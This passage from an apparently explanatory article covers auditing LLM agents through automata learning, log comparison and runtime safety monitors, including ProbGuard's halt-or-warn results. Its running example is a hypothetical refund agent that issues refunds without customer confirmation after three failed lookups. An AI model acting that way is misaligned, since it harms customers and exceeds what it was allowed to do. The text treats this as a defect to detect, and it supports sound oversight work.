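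If the agent's answers vary, a single run that fails to reproduce the path is only weak evidence against it. *Chronicle* (2026) makes incidents easier to reproduce by replaying chosen parts of a recorded run and executing the rest afresh. For the refund agent, the software would return the three recorded errors and let the language model and the harness respond to them. Replaying the whole run would confirm nothing, because the agent would make no decisions. In a test on six recorded failures, full replay made no model calls and reproduced every run identically 20 times. For partial replay, the auditor needs access to the harness, or at least simulated tools that can return the recorded results.

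### When there is no violating path

If the search finds nothing and the agent passes all the tests, the result of black-box checking is, in Pellen and colleagues' wording, that "no evidence was found" of a violation. Certainty would require assumptions they call "typically unrealistic", such as a limit on the number of states. A finding should therefore list the sessions or tests behind it and the assumptions it depends on.

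An auditor with only a log might also want to state how complete it is. *The confidence in our k-Tails* calls a log k-complete if no further trace would change the model that k-tails builds from it, and gives a way to estimate whether a log is k-complete. But a k-complete log can still produce an incorrect model. If an agent never made more than three lookups and always asked, the ten sessions behind the four-state model would be k-complete for k = 1, yet that model allows 400 lookups.

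Here is how an auditor could word a finding from 300 logged sessions:

> In 300 sessions the shop recorded between 1 and 14 October 2026, the agent issued no refund without first asking and receiving a yes. If later sessions are independent and take place under the same conditions, fewer than 1% will contain an unconfirmed refund (95% confidence). No recorded session has three failed lookups in a row, so the log provides no evidence of what the agent does in that case.

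Only the last sentence of the finding required the automaton, because it identifies situations that never occur in the log. A text search would have been enough for the rest.

An auditor who used L* with random tests could write:

> The auditor learned a three-state automaton that has no path to an unconfirmed refund. The agent matched it on all 369 test sequences, each made of four inputs drawn at random from the same four symbols. If the agent's answers are repeatable, the automaton is wrong on at most 1% of such sequences (95% confidence). The 1% bound does not apply to customers' sessions. The tests could also have missed a violation triggered by only one particular sequence of four inputs.

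For the W-method, suppose the auditor has the five-state automaton and allows for three extra states. The suffixes *yes* and *error, error* tell all five states apart, and the method then needs 2,048 sessions, or 34 hours at a minute each. The finding could read:

The agent refunds without asking for confirmation after a third failed lookup in a row. It did so in all 20 sessions with the inputs *request, error, error, error*. The agent matched a five-state automaton on all 2,048 W-method tests. If it has at most eight states for these four inputs, and its answers are repeatable, it makes no unconfirmed refund at any other point.

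All three findings can be true of the same defective agent. The last one needs its state bound only for the claim that there is no other route to an unconfirmed refund. A correct record of the 20 sessions is enough to establish the violation.

### Comparing two releases

When the vendor announces a repair, the auditor can learn a second automaton and compare it with the first. Hendriks, van der Meer and Oortwijn (2022), in *A Multi-level Methodology for Behavioral Comparison of Software-Intensive Systems*, recommend first comparing the sequences that each automaton accepts, then examining states and transitions only where those sequences differ. Two diagrams can look different and still describe the same behaviour, especially if they come from logs. In a trial at ASML, which makes machines for producing computer chips, the method helped engineers find unintended changes between software versions.

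If the automata differ, the comparison yields an input sequence on which they disagree. The auditor should run this sequence on both releases, or on the new one alone if the vendor has withdrawn the old one and its answers are on file, because the automata may differ only because the tests did. Suppose the auditor examines the same defective agent twice, each time with 369 fresh random sequences of four inputs. Each round has a 24% chance of missing the defect, so there is a 36% chance that exactly one round finds it and the agent appears to have changed. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers, avoids this problem by reusing a fixed set of tests. An auditor can do the same by keeping every test and counterexample from the first round.

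Logs are harder to compare because customers supply different inputs each time. Bao, Busany and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Log Differencing*, build a k-tails model of each log and test every transition for a change in probability:

Z = (p₁ − p₂ − d) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ is the larger observed frequency, p₂ is the smaller, and n₁ and n₂ are the corresponding numbers of visits to the state. The user chooses d, the smallest difference worth reporting. The program also attaches a recorded trace to each difference for the auditor to check.

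Suppose another lookup follows 15 of 300 lookups in the old log and 30 of 300 in the new one. With d = 0.01, Z is about 1.87 and the p-value about 0.03, so the program reports a change. But the agent may be the same, and its database may now fail twice as often. If the log records inputs, the auditor can avoid this mistake by comparing the agent's responses to each input separately.

The test also misses many real differences when logs are small. On artificial logs from 13 models, it found a median of 38% of the real differences with 100 traces per log, 73% with 1,000 and 81% with 2,000. It could not confirm the vendor's repair of the refund agent. The 8,000 requests to the old release produced 20 third lookups, one of which led to an unconfirmed refund. Even if none of 20 third lookups in the new release did so, the p-value would be about 0.15 with d = 0, and 20 cases are too few for the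 formula.

*AgentAssay* (2026) instead compresses each run into a "behavioral fingerprint", which includes the run's length and how often the agent used each tool, and tests whether the average fingerprint has shifted. This is a reasonable way to notice a broad change, but one unconfirmed refund in 8,000 sessions would barely move the average.

The auditor can first compare two logs of the same release to find out how much difference is normal. *Comparing Constraints Mined From Execution Logs to Understand Software Evolution* (2020) did this with two runs of a drone simulator before introducing changes. The normal difference can be large for agents. Yagubyan cites an earlier experiment in which question-answering agents produced 2.0 to 4.2 different action sequences in ten runs of the same task. A new sequence in the second log is therefore weak evidence of a new release.

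### When a finding expires

Once the agent changes, a confirmed violation still holds for the version that committed it, but a finding of no violation is no longer supported. The agent can change even if its language model stays the same.

In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code complained that its work had got worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), three changes to the product caused the decline, and the model's weights stayed the same. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort. On 26 March it began to clear the model's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug repeated the clearing on every later turn (Willison, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, 2026). On 16 April Anthropic added a prompt instruction meant to shorten answers,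 which it withdrew four days later.

Anthropic reports that the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation, and that its own evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems. An outsider would probably have done no better. For example, a test program that never pauses for an hour would not have triggered the bug of 26 March.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends repeating a fixed set of tests whenever the model or its provider, the prompt templates, the retrieval ranking or the underlying documents change. For an agent, changes to the tools, their error messages, the memory or the retry rules should also trigger the tests. An audit report can list all these items and state that its negative findings lapse when any of them changes. Renewing a finding takes less work than the first audit. If the new release of the refund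 agent passes the same 2,048 tests, the old automaton still describes it, again assuming the agent has at most eight states. Tests that exercise the defect will fail if the vendor has repaired it, because the old automaton predicts the defective behavior.

### Warnings while the agent runs

Between audits, a learned model can also monitor live sessions. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that intervenes before a violation. A domain expert first chooses yes/no statements about the situation, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state. The program counts the transitions between states in recorded runs and builds a Markov chain from the counts. While the agent works, a model checker calculates the probability that it will stay safe, given its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ,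 the monitor either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

The main experiment used simulated household agents running GPT-4o-mini, with 30 traces per task for learning the chain:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
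| warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Halting at the strictest threshold prevents nearly all unsafe runs, but it also prevents more than four fifths of the tasks that would otherwise be completed. Warning the agent looks like the better compromise. In a separate driving-simulator experiment without a language model, the monitor's false-alarm rate in safe runs was 0% at θ = 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

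Thirty traces are too few for a formal guarantee. Wang and colleagues calculate that, for the driving scenarios, the monitor would need 185 to 1,016 traces to estimate the probability of a violation to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. For the household tasks, which they hold to a stricter guarantee, it would need from 530 to about 100,000. These figures assume that the next state depends only on the current one. They acknowledge that a coarse choice of states can break this assumption and bias the risk estimates.

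Thirty sessions of the refund agent would have a 0.4% chance of containing the defect. Even a perfect chain would give little warning. While the third lookup is pending, the agent has a 95% chance of staying safe, which is above every threshold in the table. The refund becomes certain only when the third *error* arrives, one step before the agent issues it. A fixed check in the harness that blocks any REFUND without a recorded *yes* would be simpler and need no learning. Prediction is more useful where danger builds up gradually, as with an unattended stove.

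### What to ask the developer for

A developer can make an audit much stronger without revealing the model's weights. The table ranks six kinds of help by how much of the evidence depends on the assumption each one secures. The ranking is a judgement and assumes the auditor wants to run L*.

| Help | Assumption it secures | Risk for the refund audit without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Frozen version | All answers come from one agent | The automaton mixes two releases |
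| 2. Simulated tools | The auditor can choose every input without causing harm | The auditor can't send three *errors* |
| 3. Clean reset | Every query starts in the same state | Earlier refunds affect later answers |
| 4. Complete logs | The record contains every relevant event | Nobody can compare tests with real sessions |
| 5. Bound on harness states | The W-method's tests are sufficient | The absence of other violations stays unproven |
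| 6. Tool list | The alphabet has no gaps | A second, rarely used refund tool goes unnoticed |

For an auditor who can't run the agent at all, complete logs become the top priority. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) observes that the harness is where audit evidence "is produced or lost", and that current traces omit important fields. It proposes giving each record entry a cryptographic fingerprint that depends on the previous entry, so that anyone can detect later changes. However, the fingerprints can't reveal an event that the harness never recorded. The tool list ranks last only because logs and simulated tools reveal most of it, but it is the easiest item to provide, so there is little reason not to ask for it.

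A regulator or a business customer could require all six without access to the model's internals. Five of them also let the vendor keep its prompts and code private. But a vendor that rents its language model can freeze the agent only if the AI company keeps the same model version available.

By contrast, someone has to inspect the harness to verify the bound on its states. An inspector with that access may not need to learn the harness's part of the automaton. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes AgentProof, a program that checks rules directly on an agent's workflow graph, using the same pairing of states as above. If the graph includes the fallback after the third error, this kind of check would find the unconfirmed refund without any test sessions.

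But the harness is only part of the agent, and a language model that receives the whole conversation can count the errors itself even if the harness stores nothing. A bound on harness states limits the agent's states only if the developer also limits what the model can carry over from earlier turns, for example by giving it a short summary with a fixed set of possible values. Few conversational agents work that way, so in most audits the state bound will remain an assumption.
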